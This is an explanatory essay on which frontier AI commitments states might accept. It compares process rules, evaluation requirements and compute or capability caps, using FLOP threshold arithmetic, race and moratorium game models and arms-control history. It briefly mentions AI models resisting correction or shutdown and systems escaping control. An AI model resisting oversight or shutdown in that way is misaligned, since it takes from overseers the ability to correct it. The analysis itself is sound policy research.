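# Which frontier AI commitments states are likely to accept: process rules, evaluation requirements or capability caps

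## What separates a process rule, an evaluation requirement and a capability cap?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, but the models could cause harm elsewhere too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) lists the risks that recent models have brought: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. Governments can try to reduce these risks by passing domestic laws and by making commitments to one another about what they and their companies will do.

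A government can make three main kinds of promise about frontier AI: that developers will follow certain procedures (a process rule), that someone will test their models (an evaluation requirement), or that models will stay below a certain level of capability (a capability cap). A company can satisfy a process rule with a model of any ability, while a cap forbids models above the limit. A state that has accepted a process rule has therefore not agreed to any limit on capability.

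### Compute and tests

Most proposals rest on two measurements: how much computation went into a model, and what the model can do.

A model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. For a language model, the data are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations in this process. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute at which a rule starts to apply. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, because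 some large models pose little risk, some small ones may pose a lot, and better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability.

The second measurement comes from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes how analysts first study how someone might misuse a model and choose a capability threshold, the level of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary. Testers then measure whether the model has reached it. A developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harm only if it falls below the threshold. The result depends on how hard testers try to draw out the model's full ability, because a weak effort can make a capable model look safe.

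### The three definitions

A process rule is an obligation to follow a procedure, regardless of what the model can do. A treaty clause might read: "Each Party shall require developers of frontier models in its territory to publish a safety framework and to report serious incidents within fifteen days." An inspector would check for the framework and look for unreported incidents.

An evaluation requirement is an obligation to have a model tested for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, whether or not the result has consequences. For example, a clause might read: "Each Party shall ensure that its AI security institute tests every frontier model before release for the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon." An AI security institute is a government body that tests advanced models. This clause attaches no consequence to the result, so a model that showed this ability could still be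 released without any breach. A second sentence forbidding release until the developer had added safeguards would make the clause far more demanding, but it would still be an evaluation requirement.

A capability cap is an obligation not to build or deploy models beyond a stated limit. Negotiators can set the limit directly, by naming a test and a score that no model may exceed. They can also set it indirectly, through a proxy such as training compute, as in "No Party shall train, or allow anyone in its territory to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP." *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) presents a draft treaty whose main provision is a ban on development above an agreed amount of compute.

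Capping ability directly looks more sensible than capping compute, because ability is closer to what people fear. But nobody can measure the ability of a model that does not yet exist, so a developer can find out that it has broken such a cap only after building at least part of the model. Compute can be known in advance, which is much of the appeal of capping it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that even if an inspector proved that a model used fewer than X operations, or scored below Y on a risk test, someone would still have to show that X or Y addresses the danger.

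### Binding a state and binding a developer

Treaties bind states, but companies train most frontier models, so a state that accepts any of these clauses has to pass the duty on to companies by statute, licence or regulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit. Its article on training commits each party to prohibit training above certain thresholds and not to conduct such training itself. Without the second commitment, a government could outlaw large training runs by companies and continue its own in a military laboratory.

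States and AI developers can make separate commitments. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, 27 nations and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, while 16 developers signed their own set of safety commitments, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). A company's commitment places no duty on the state where it is headquartered.

A state can also accept a commitment that currently applies to no developer. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, where no company has trained a frontier model, using a threshold of 10^26 operations. If one of these governments signed a cap at that level, it would not have to stop any known training run. Its signature might matter diplomatically, or later, but it would be little evidence of what the United States or China would accept. Even the easier duties are mostly non-binding in this group. Only 22 percent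 of the provisions they found are in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

### Conduct and result

International lawyers also distinguish obligations of conduct from obligations of result, a distinction the International Court of Justice relied on in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. An obligation of conduct requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to reach an objective, and a state that does so is not in breach if it still falls short. Under an obligation of result, a state is in breach whenever it does not achieve the result.

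The distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result doesn't separate process rules from caps, because both can be obligations of result. The Court put the duties to publish emissions inventories and to communicate information in that category, since a state either publishes an inventory or doesn't. A duty to publish a safety framework seems to be the same kind of obligation. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* also classes the Kyoto Protocol's limit on each developed country's emissions, the nearest thing to a cap in climate law, as an obligation of result. It contrasts this limit with the general duty not to cause significant harm across borders, which it reads as an obligation of conduct.

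A small change in the wording of an AI cap could determine whether a company's secret training run puts the state in breach. If the state promises that no run above the limit will take place on its territory, one secret run breaches that promise, however hard officials were looking for it. If the state instead promises to take all feasible measures to prevent such runs, it may not be in breach. A government that doubts it can police its companies has good reason to prefer the second wording, while its rivals have good reason to prefer the first.

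The Court gave two cautions that also apply to AI commitments. First, the two types of obligation are not strictly separate, and neither is automatically more demanding. Second, when the result a state must deliver is the adoption of policies, adopting them as a formality does not meet the obligation, because the policies must be able to achieve their goal. If the parties to an AI treaty had promised one another working safety policies, this reasoning would help a party complain about another whose policies were only a formality.

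### Obligation, precision and delegation

How firmly a rule binds is separate from what it requires. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides the standard vocabulary, scoring international rules on three dimensions. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is how far the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret and apply the rule and to settle disputes.

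Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise but delegates almost nothing. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is also binding, but most of its substantive commitments are general exhortations. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, a security accord between the Cold War blocs, is moderately precise and explicitly nonbinding.

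Abbott and colleagues deliberately keep content out of the scheme. They note that a declaration with no legal force can have the same substance as a treaty. So any of the three kinds of AI commitment can be hard or soft. Incident reporting is a process rule, and EU law makes it compulsory for the largest models. But if two presidents announced that neither country would train a model above 10^27 FLOP, and added that the announcement created no legal obligation, they would have agreed to a capability cap that was very precise but not binding, with no outside body to apply it.

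A precise rule can still be lax. In the article's example, a road sign saying "drive slowly" may slow drivers more than a limit of 55 miles per hour if they normally drive at 50. Similarly, a cap of 10^35 FLOP would be precise but would stop nobody. Vagueness is a problem where delegation is low, because the states whose conduct is in question then interpret the rules. If a process rule demands "adequate safeguards" and no outside body decides what is adequate, each government will decide for itself. Legally binding rules may also allow withdrawal. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if, in its own judgment, extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. A legally binding AI cap with such a clause might be no more effective than a pledge once one side believed it was losing.

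### One model under three rules

Take a language model with 4 × 10^11 parameters (400 billion) and a developer who trains it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens (15 trillion). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for large models of the common "dense transformer" design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

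The 6 has a simple origin. Running one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more. For this model:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved gives the same figure. Nvidia H100 chips have a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10,000 of them running at half that speed would need about 84 days. An outsider who knows which chips a developer used, how many and for how long can therefore check the developer's claim.

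A law could set a threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. This model used 3.6 times that much compute. The consequences would depend on what the law requires or prohibits above the threshold.

Under a process rule, a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold notifies an authority and carries on. Under an evaluation requirement, the developer must hand the model to evaluators, and may or may not have to wait for their verdict. Under a cap, nobody may train the model at all. To stay below the threshold, the developer of a 400-billion-parameter model could keep that size and cut the training data to about 4.2 trillion tokens, or shrink both by nearly half, to roughly 210 billion parameters and 7.9 trillion tokens. Either change would produce a different and probably weaker model.

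Higher stakes also require more accurate compute estimates. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30 percent margin of error, so a run that used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be recorded as 0.95 × 10^25, just under the threshold. Few people will care if crossing the threshold only triggers paperwork, but under a ban the error would make an illegal model appear legal. The choice of what to count could also determine whether a model is legal. The Commission includes later stages such as fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained model. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually added only about 1 percent more compute. That reason weakens as developers use more compute in the later stages.

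They also recommended using compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve notification and testing, and warned against using it alone to determine a model's restrictions. By that advice, the threshold is a sound basis for the report and the test, but not for a permanent ban like the one in Miotti's treaty.

### Hard cases

Real proposals do not always fit one definition. Most can be sorted by asking whether the developer of an extremely capable model could ever comply by taking the right steps. The rule is a cap only if the model's ability or size rules out compliance whatever the developer does.

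An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a model is found to have a stated capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such commitments as a key part of the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. In its example, a developer that finds its model can give novices meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction must add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. This is an evaluation requirement with a consequence, since someone has to test the model for the capability, and the developer may proceed once the precautions are in place. If the commitment instead required a halt that no safeguard could lift, it would be a capability cap that took effect only when a model reached it. Without a duty to test, the capability may never be officially found, leaving the commitment as little more than a published document.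 The conditions are also often imprecise. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capability, so two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model had crossed one.

A licence that is conditional on a test can be an evaluation requirement or a cap, depending on the grounds for refusing it. If the regulator grants the licence once the developer shows that its safeguards hold, a model of any ability can in principle qualify, and the rule is an evaluation requirement with a serious consequence for failing. If the regulator must refuse any model that scores above a set level, whatever its safeguards, the rule is a cap, which the test enforces. A draft agreement that doesn't specify the grounds for refusal therefore leaves its most important term undecided.

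A ban on one use, such as generating sexual images of children, restricts what people do with a model rather than the model itself, so it is none of the three. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions address what an actor does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Enforcement therefore begins only after someone has done harm. The same concern can also produce a narrow capability cap. Whether a model can generate sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, so a law could forbid the release of any model that can.

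The hardest case to classify is a rule that a human must control the use of a weapon, for instance by approving each launch. It belongs with the use bans because it governs weapon systems, which may contain no frontier model, and places no obligation on the companies that train such models. Its wording could still make it look like a process rule, since it requires someone to take a step regardless of what the machine can do. A nuclear power could comply fully while its laboratories built whatever they liked, so its consent is very little evidence of whether it would accept a process rule on frontier AI, let alone a cap.

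## Why would a state agree to restrict its own AI development?

A government that restricts its own AI developers gives up something definite for an uncertain benefit. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) mentions estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year worldwide. A country that slows down may lose part of its share and fall behind a military rival. If the agreement includes inspections, the country also has to let foreigners into places where it keeps secrets, and perhaps let them judge matters it used to decide alone. In return, it hopes for protection from a danger it shares with everyone, such as a model that nobody can control. But its own restraint removes only part of that danger, because the rival may keep building, openly or in secret.

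A state may also agree to restrictions to improve or protect its position relative to rivals. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims states have in arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage. The Nixon administration pursued several of these at once when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. A state that is behind in AI might support a cap to hold back the leader, and the leader might support the same cap to preserve its lead.

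### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who think an AI agreement is impossible often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, police question two suspects in separate rooms. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both betray than if they both keep quiet. If AI development works like this, each country will race even if it is certain its rival has stopped, and a promise to stop is worth little without a penalty for breaking it.

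In a trust game, also known as an assurance game or stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained too, and races only if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint is stable because neither side gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, so two countries that would both rather stop can still end up racing out of fear. The difficulty is for each side to become sure of the other. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, points out that once they are sure, a treaty in a trust game strictly needs no enforcement.

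Which game the two countries are in depends on what they think they could win and lose. Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, give a simple condition. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets a benefit A, and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

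(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left side, restraint becomes stable and the countries face a coordination problem.

Abraham and colleagues also model a longer race, in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn smaller returns until it does. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings high returns in the meantime. If the prize outweighs the shared risk, an agreement could become harder to sustain as the parties begin to think AGI is close.

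*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust game, because anyone who thinks superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage should also expect a race towards it to risk war between great powers and loss of control. That seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a government will give more weight to the advantage or to the risks.

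### A model of a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) examines when a state would accept one kind of capability cap, a moratorium on superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant work. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence.

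The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead, taking in computing power, research progress and the size of the economy. At zero the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. If W is 1, the winner takes everything. Hostility between the states pushes W up, and benefits that spill over to the loser push it down.
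- The cost of lost control, C, is the harm to both states if the winner's system escapes control, measured against the value of winning. If C is 3, the catastrophe is three times as bad as winning is good.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is high, a lead or a sprint does less to determine who wins.

Each state either pauses or races. Racing improves its chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, whereas a pausing state can win with no such risk.

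Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave outcomes this severe at least a 10 percent chance. An earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent, while median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 percent. None of these surveys measured how much danger a race adds compared with a pause, so the 15 percent is a judgement.

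The combinations of variables produce four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, the possible catastrophe is so bad that both states pause.
- In Preemption, both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In Trust, both mutual pausing and mutual racing are stable.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

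The paper's formulas give the range of C for each world. If the states are level, W is 1 and σ is 0.1, they are in Preemption when C is below about 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is higher. If σ is 0.2, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because sprinting gains a state less when it is less certain what it takes to succeed.

Subversion requires one state to have a lead over the other. If σ is 0.1 and the frontrunner leads by 0.2 on the paper's scale, the frontrunner wins an equal contest 88 percent of the time. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner will pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard will race, so a treaty would have to offer it something besides safety.

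### A worked illustration

Suppose, for simplicity, that the two states are level and that a state racing alone is sure to win. The numbers below are illustrative and aren't estimates of the real stakes.

If winning is worth 1 (W = 1), a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each state, because each has an even chance of winning safely. A state that races alone has an 85 percent chance of winning and a 15 percent chance of losing C, so it gets 0.85 − 0.15C. If both race, each gets 0.425 − 0.15C. A state that pauses while its rival races cannot win but still has a 15 percent chance of losing C, so it gets −0.15C.

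| What the two states do | Payoff if C = 1 | Payoff if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| It pauses, rival races | −0.15 | −0.60 |

If C is 1, a state does better to race whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 4, a state does better to pause when its rival has paused, so it is a trust game. The game switches from one to the other when 0.85 − 0.15C equals 0.5, at a C of about 2.33. Above that threshold, a mutual pause is stable without any monitoring. If losing is less bad and W is 0.7, a mutual pause is worth 0.65 and the threshold falls to about 1.33.

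The assumed risk from racing matters even more. With W at 1, the threshold is 9 at a risk of 5 percent, 2.33 at 15 percent and about 0.67 at 30 percent. Two governments could agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about the treaty, because one trusts its engineers more and so assumes a lower risk.

Even above the threshold, pausing is the better choice for a state only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to pause too. When C is 4, that likelihood has to be at least 63 percent.

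Monitoring can make a pause stable below the threshold. Suppose that when one state races alone, its rival may detect this in time to start racing too. With W and C both at 1, the cheater gets 0.70 if its rival fails to detect the race and 0.275 if the rival detects it. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches about 47 percent. That chance would have to be about 82 percent if there were no shared danger (C = 0), but only about 12 percent if C were 2. A government that fears catastrophe can therefore accept weaker inspection of its rival.

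Detection also has to lead to a response. The hawkish American defence institute NIPP (2026) complains that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to keep the arms control process alive. If a government acted on only half the violations it found, the 47 percent in the example would become 94 percent.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, two states that pause still compete, but safely, and one eventually wins. A lasting cap would be more like mutual restraint in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which leaves things as they are. A state deciding whether to break that restraint has no defeat to avoid, so it weighs only the prize of winning against the risk of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, restraint is stable once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 10 percent. A state negotiating a cap would want to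 know whether it was agreeing to a slower contest or a lasting halt.

Roussel and colleagues list other limits of their model. The states choose only once, though in reality they could change course many times. The model includes only two states, and the researchers expect that adding more would narrow the conditions under which a moratorium is possible. The race ends when one state succeeds, although the loser might carry on and cause a catastrophe of its own. Each state is treated as a single decision-maker, with no elections or competing agencies.

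In the paper's model, a state can only race or pause. It can't continue development with more safety, which is roughly what process rules and evaluation requirements would involve. The paper suggests that this third option might be rational in a "Goldilocks" zone, under very specific circumstances, but doesn't model it. Its results are therefore relevant to capability caps but much less so to the milder commitments.

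They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, pointing to expert statements, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the creation of safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how a head of government would compare catastrophe with defeat by a rival, which is what C measures. Setting up an institute is cheap, so a government could do it even with a C well below 1.

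The value of W is also debatable. James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not let a country safely disarm or invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, the loser keeps its most important protection and W is well below 1, at least between nuclear powers. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, so a false belief that the winner takes all could still drive a race. Governments may be able to lower W themselves. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States build up its resilience and its ability to counter AI-enabled attacks, whoever leads. They offer this as an alternative to both racing and restraint, but a state that could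 survive losing would also have less to fear from a pause.

### Why arms control is rare

Weapons are expensive, and two rivals that both arm may end up no safer than if neither had. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully explain why they arm anyway. A state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in, and if they would catch any cheating straight away, neither side needs to trust the other. Fear of cheating therefore does not explain why states so often keep inspectors out.

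Their answer is that inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how the base is laid out and how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough that secret arming isn't worth the risk, but not so much that the monitoring state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the deal. This is the transparency–security trade-off. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible.

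In the paper's formal model, if inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. The model also predicts that states can agree to limits without inspections, in a "closed deal," where spies and satellites are enough to detect cheating. Where they need inspectors, they can make an "open deal" only if inspection is reasonably safe.

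The great powers' negotiations between the world wars fit this pattern. They agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where foreign agents could count them. They failed to limit air forces, because a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers and only close inspection would reveal the switch. Britain resisted such inspection partly because it would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen.

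Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work. The office that had concealed the programmes also ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by limiting what inspectors could see. The United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles instead gave inspectors narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

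Coe and Vaynman chose widely different settings, and the trade-off explains well which weapons states limited and how they monitored them. The arms races in these settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this doesn't establish how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Their model assumes that new weapons hurt only the rival. Dangerous AI could also hurt the state that builds it, which would make cheating less attractive and reduce the monitoring a deal needs.

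### What each kind of commitment costs

A state usually gives away the least by agreeing to a process rule. A developer that publishes a safety framework decides what to put in it, and any foreign government can read it without sending an inspector. Incident reporting is harder to check, because a company can hide an incident from a rival state, and an honest report could reveal a weakness in the company's security. Neither duty takes much time. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests that puts AI models in strategic situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game.

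Abraham and colleagues' condition helps explain why. Suppose that following a process rule alone cuts a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 49 percent. By complying, the country loses 1 percent of A − B, which a small reduction in shared danger would offset. But if the rule produces only paperwork, c is close to zero and the country gets almost nothing in return. Governments may accept process rules because they give up little by complying, so their acceptance is poor evidence that the rules work.

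Whether a state would accept an evaluation requirement depends mostly on who does the testing. If each state's own institute tests its models, the models' secrets stay in the country, but rivals have to take the results on trust. Foreign experts would make the results more convincing but put those secrets at greater risk. The results can also be sensitive in themselves. A model that is very good at finding flaws in software is useful for espionage, and a rival could learn from a test report how good it is. Testing before release also takes time, which matters more to a country that is only a few months ahead.

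Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could inspect a state and disclose only whether it was complying. For AI, that might mean reporting only a pass or a fail. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to report violations and keep out spies. The United States, for example, reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

Of the three kinds of commitment, a cap weakens a state's relative position the most. If being the only one to obey it would cut a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 5 percent, the reduction in shared danger would have to be worth at least 45 percent of A − B. Even a cap that is identical for both sides can favour one of them. A compute cap favours the state with better algorithms, which can get more capability out of the same number of operations. The state that is behind may also see a cap as a commitment to stay behind.

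Researchers disagree about whether a cap must also expose the most secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same and are used throughout the economy, so they think an inspector would need access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the models. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can visit a power plant and learn little about a country's conventional forces.

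Their argument is strongest against a ban on military AI alone. A cap on all training above a certain amount of compute would not require inspectors to tell civilian from military work. Coe and Vaynman say in a footnote that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, which would have been easier to check, but they would have lost the civilian ones too. A general compute cap would likewise restrict civilian AI. It would also still require some way to find out what large data centres were doing, and those data centres may handle commercial or military secrets.

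The level of a cap affects how much monitoring it needs. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have a hundred. With AI, a small violation might be decisive if the cap is set just below a decisive level of ability, but a cheater would have much further to go if the cap were far lower. A lower cap, however, means giving up more of the economic benefit.

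### Do governments care enough about shared danger?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by competition for power and security, would object that all this overstates how much governments fear a common catastrophe. NIPP is sceptical that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. The nuclear record gives this view some support. Uchaev and Kvartalnov's *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) finds that nobody has succeeded in getting nuclear weapons or climate change treated as a security threat to humanity as a whole. It studies the debates over international control of atomic energy in the 1940s and over climate cooperation from 1987 to 1992, and concludes that policymakers in a world of separate states tend to "eternalize" such threats, which seems to mean treating them as a permanent condition. Lewis Jones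 (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, describes how states openly recognise the danger of nuclear war but still rely on deterrence.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made a stronger version of the objection in 2024. He argued that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military dominance is at stake, and that a state that falls months behind might never catch up. In the model, C is how bad the catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning, so C doesn't change if both grow at the same rate. More alarming AI would make a pause easier to keep only if leaders' fear of losing control grew faster than their desire to win.

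A reasonable reply to the first objection is that the models don't require a government to care about humanity. C is the loss to the state itself, so a government that cares only about its own survival still has reason to avoid a system that would destroy it. The superpowers didn't need to put humanity first to sign the missile treaty of 1987 either. They stayed rivals and kept their other nuclear weapons, but they eliminated a whole class of missiles because each had found an acceptable way to verify the other's compliance.

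The reply to Aschenbrenner is weaker. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative shared risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation, but the theory can't establish that leaders will fear these risks more than they want to win the race. The nuclear comparison is also limited, because a state can choose not to use a nuclear weapon after building it but may have no such choice with an uncontrollable AI. Building such an AI is therefore more dangerous to the builder than building most weapons, and a rival's secret project is also more frightening.

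## What do earlier treaties show about the obligations states accept?

Governments have negotiated limits on dangerous technology for more than a century, and their treaties contain almost every kind of obligation, from filing a report to giving up a weapon. The most informative cases are those where governments tried different kinds of obligation on the same subject. If states refuse a cap on emissions and later accept a duty to report them, the kind of obligation probably affected their decision. These comparisons are imperfect because politics also change in the years between treaties.

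### Climate: from caps to self-chosen targets

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave each developed country a binding limit on its greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. Together, the limits were about 5 percent below 1990 levels. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limit. Experts reviewed each country's annual emissions inventory, and a country that exceeded its limit would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. To make the limits easier to accept, negotiators let countries buy unused allowances from one another and earn credits for cuts they funded abroad.

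The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. The Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any deal that limited emissions only in developed countries. Canada ratified the treaty, went well over its limit and withdrew before any penalty applied. The countries that stayed met their obligations, some of them by buying credits. Russia met its target with little effort because its industry had collapsed since 1990. Global emissions kept rising, mostly in countries without a cap.

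The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced the caps with a process rule. Each country must submit a target of its own choosing every five years and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. The United States and China joined on these terms, although the United States has since left twice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted their new targets by September 2025, seven months after the deadline.

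Moving from a cap to a process rule therefore brought in the two largest emitters but gave up any guarantee about total emissions. Membership also widened because the Paris Agreement asked something of developing countries, as the US Senate had demanded in 1997.

### A cap on nuclear tests

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, FAS's history of the 1974 agreement, the talks failed because the Soviet Union would not accept the verification that the other two considered necessary. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union settled for a cap of 150 kilotons on the explosive yield of any weapon they tested, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

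The limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty was a political choice, which the delegates left to their leaders. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the State Department wanted a lower limit and the Defense Department a higher one. *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), by another negotiator, adds that a limit high enough for a one-megaton test would have been hard to justify to other countries.

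The 150-kiloton cap did rule out tests that both sides had been conducting. Between 1972 and 1976, the Soviet Union carried out at least 24 tests above that limit and the United States at least 13. But Ifft also says that explosions of many megatons no longer seemed necessary, so the two governments were giving up tests they had begun to value less.

The cap was harder to verify than to agree on. Seismologists estimate the yield of an underground explosion from its seismic waves, but the strength of those waves also depends on the rock. The Soviet site had harder rock than the American one, so the same explosion produced a stronger signal there. American estimates that did not correct for this overstated the yields of Soviet tests, and accusations of cheating followed. To make estimates more accurate, the treaty provided for the two countries to exchange geological data and the true yields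 of some tests. But the exchange would begin only on ratification, which the accusations helped to block.

From 1976 both governments observed the limit anyway, and for fourteen years they did so without the verification arrangements that both had thought essential. Ifft says he still doesn't know whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded it, or how often the United States did so by accident. The negotiators had expected accidents and agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations.

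The breakthrough in verifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty came in 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and recorded how fast the shock wave crushed it, which gave a much better estimate of the yield. A new protocol allowed this method for tests planned above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection for those above 35 kilotons. The treaty entered into force in December 1990.

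Rival states can evidently keep to a cap that they cannot verify well, at least when a small breach gains little. A 160-kiloton test, for example, would not have changed the nuclear balance. States could not show the same tolerance under an AI cap set just below a decisive level of ability, because even a small breach could give a rival that ability.

### Bans with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has 189 parties and no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has 193 parties, imposes a similar ban on chemical weapons and has a permanent body of inspectors who visit weapons depots and chemical plants.

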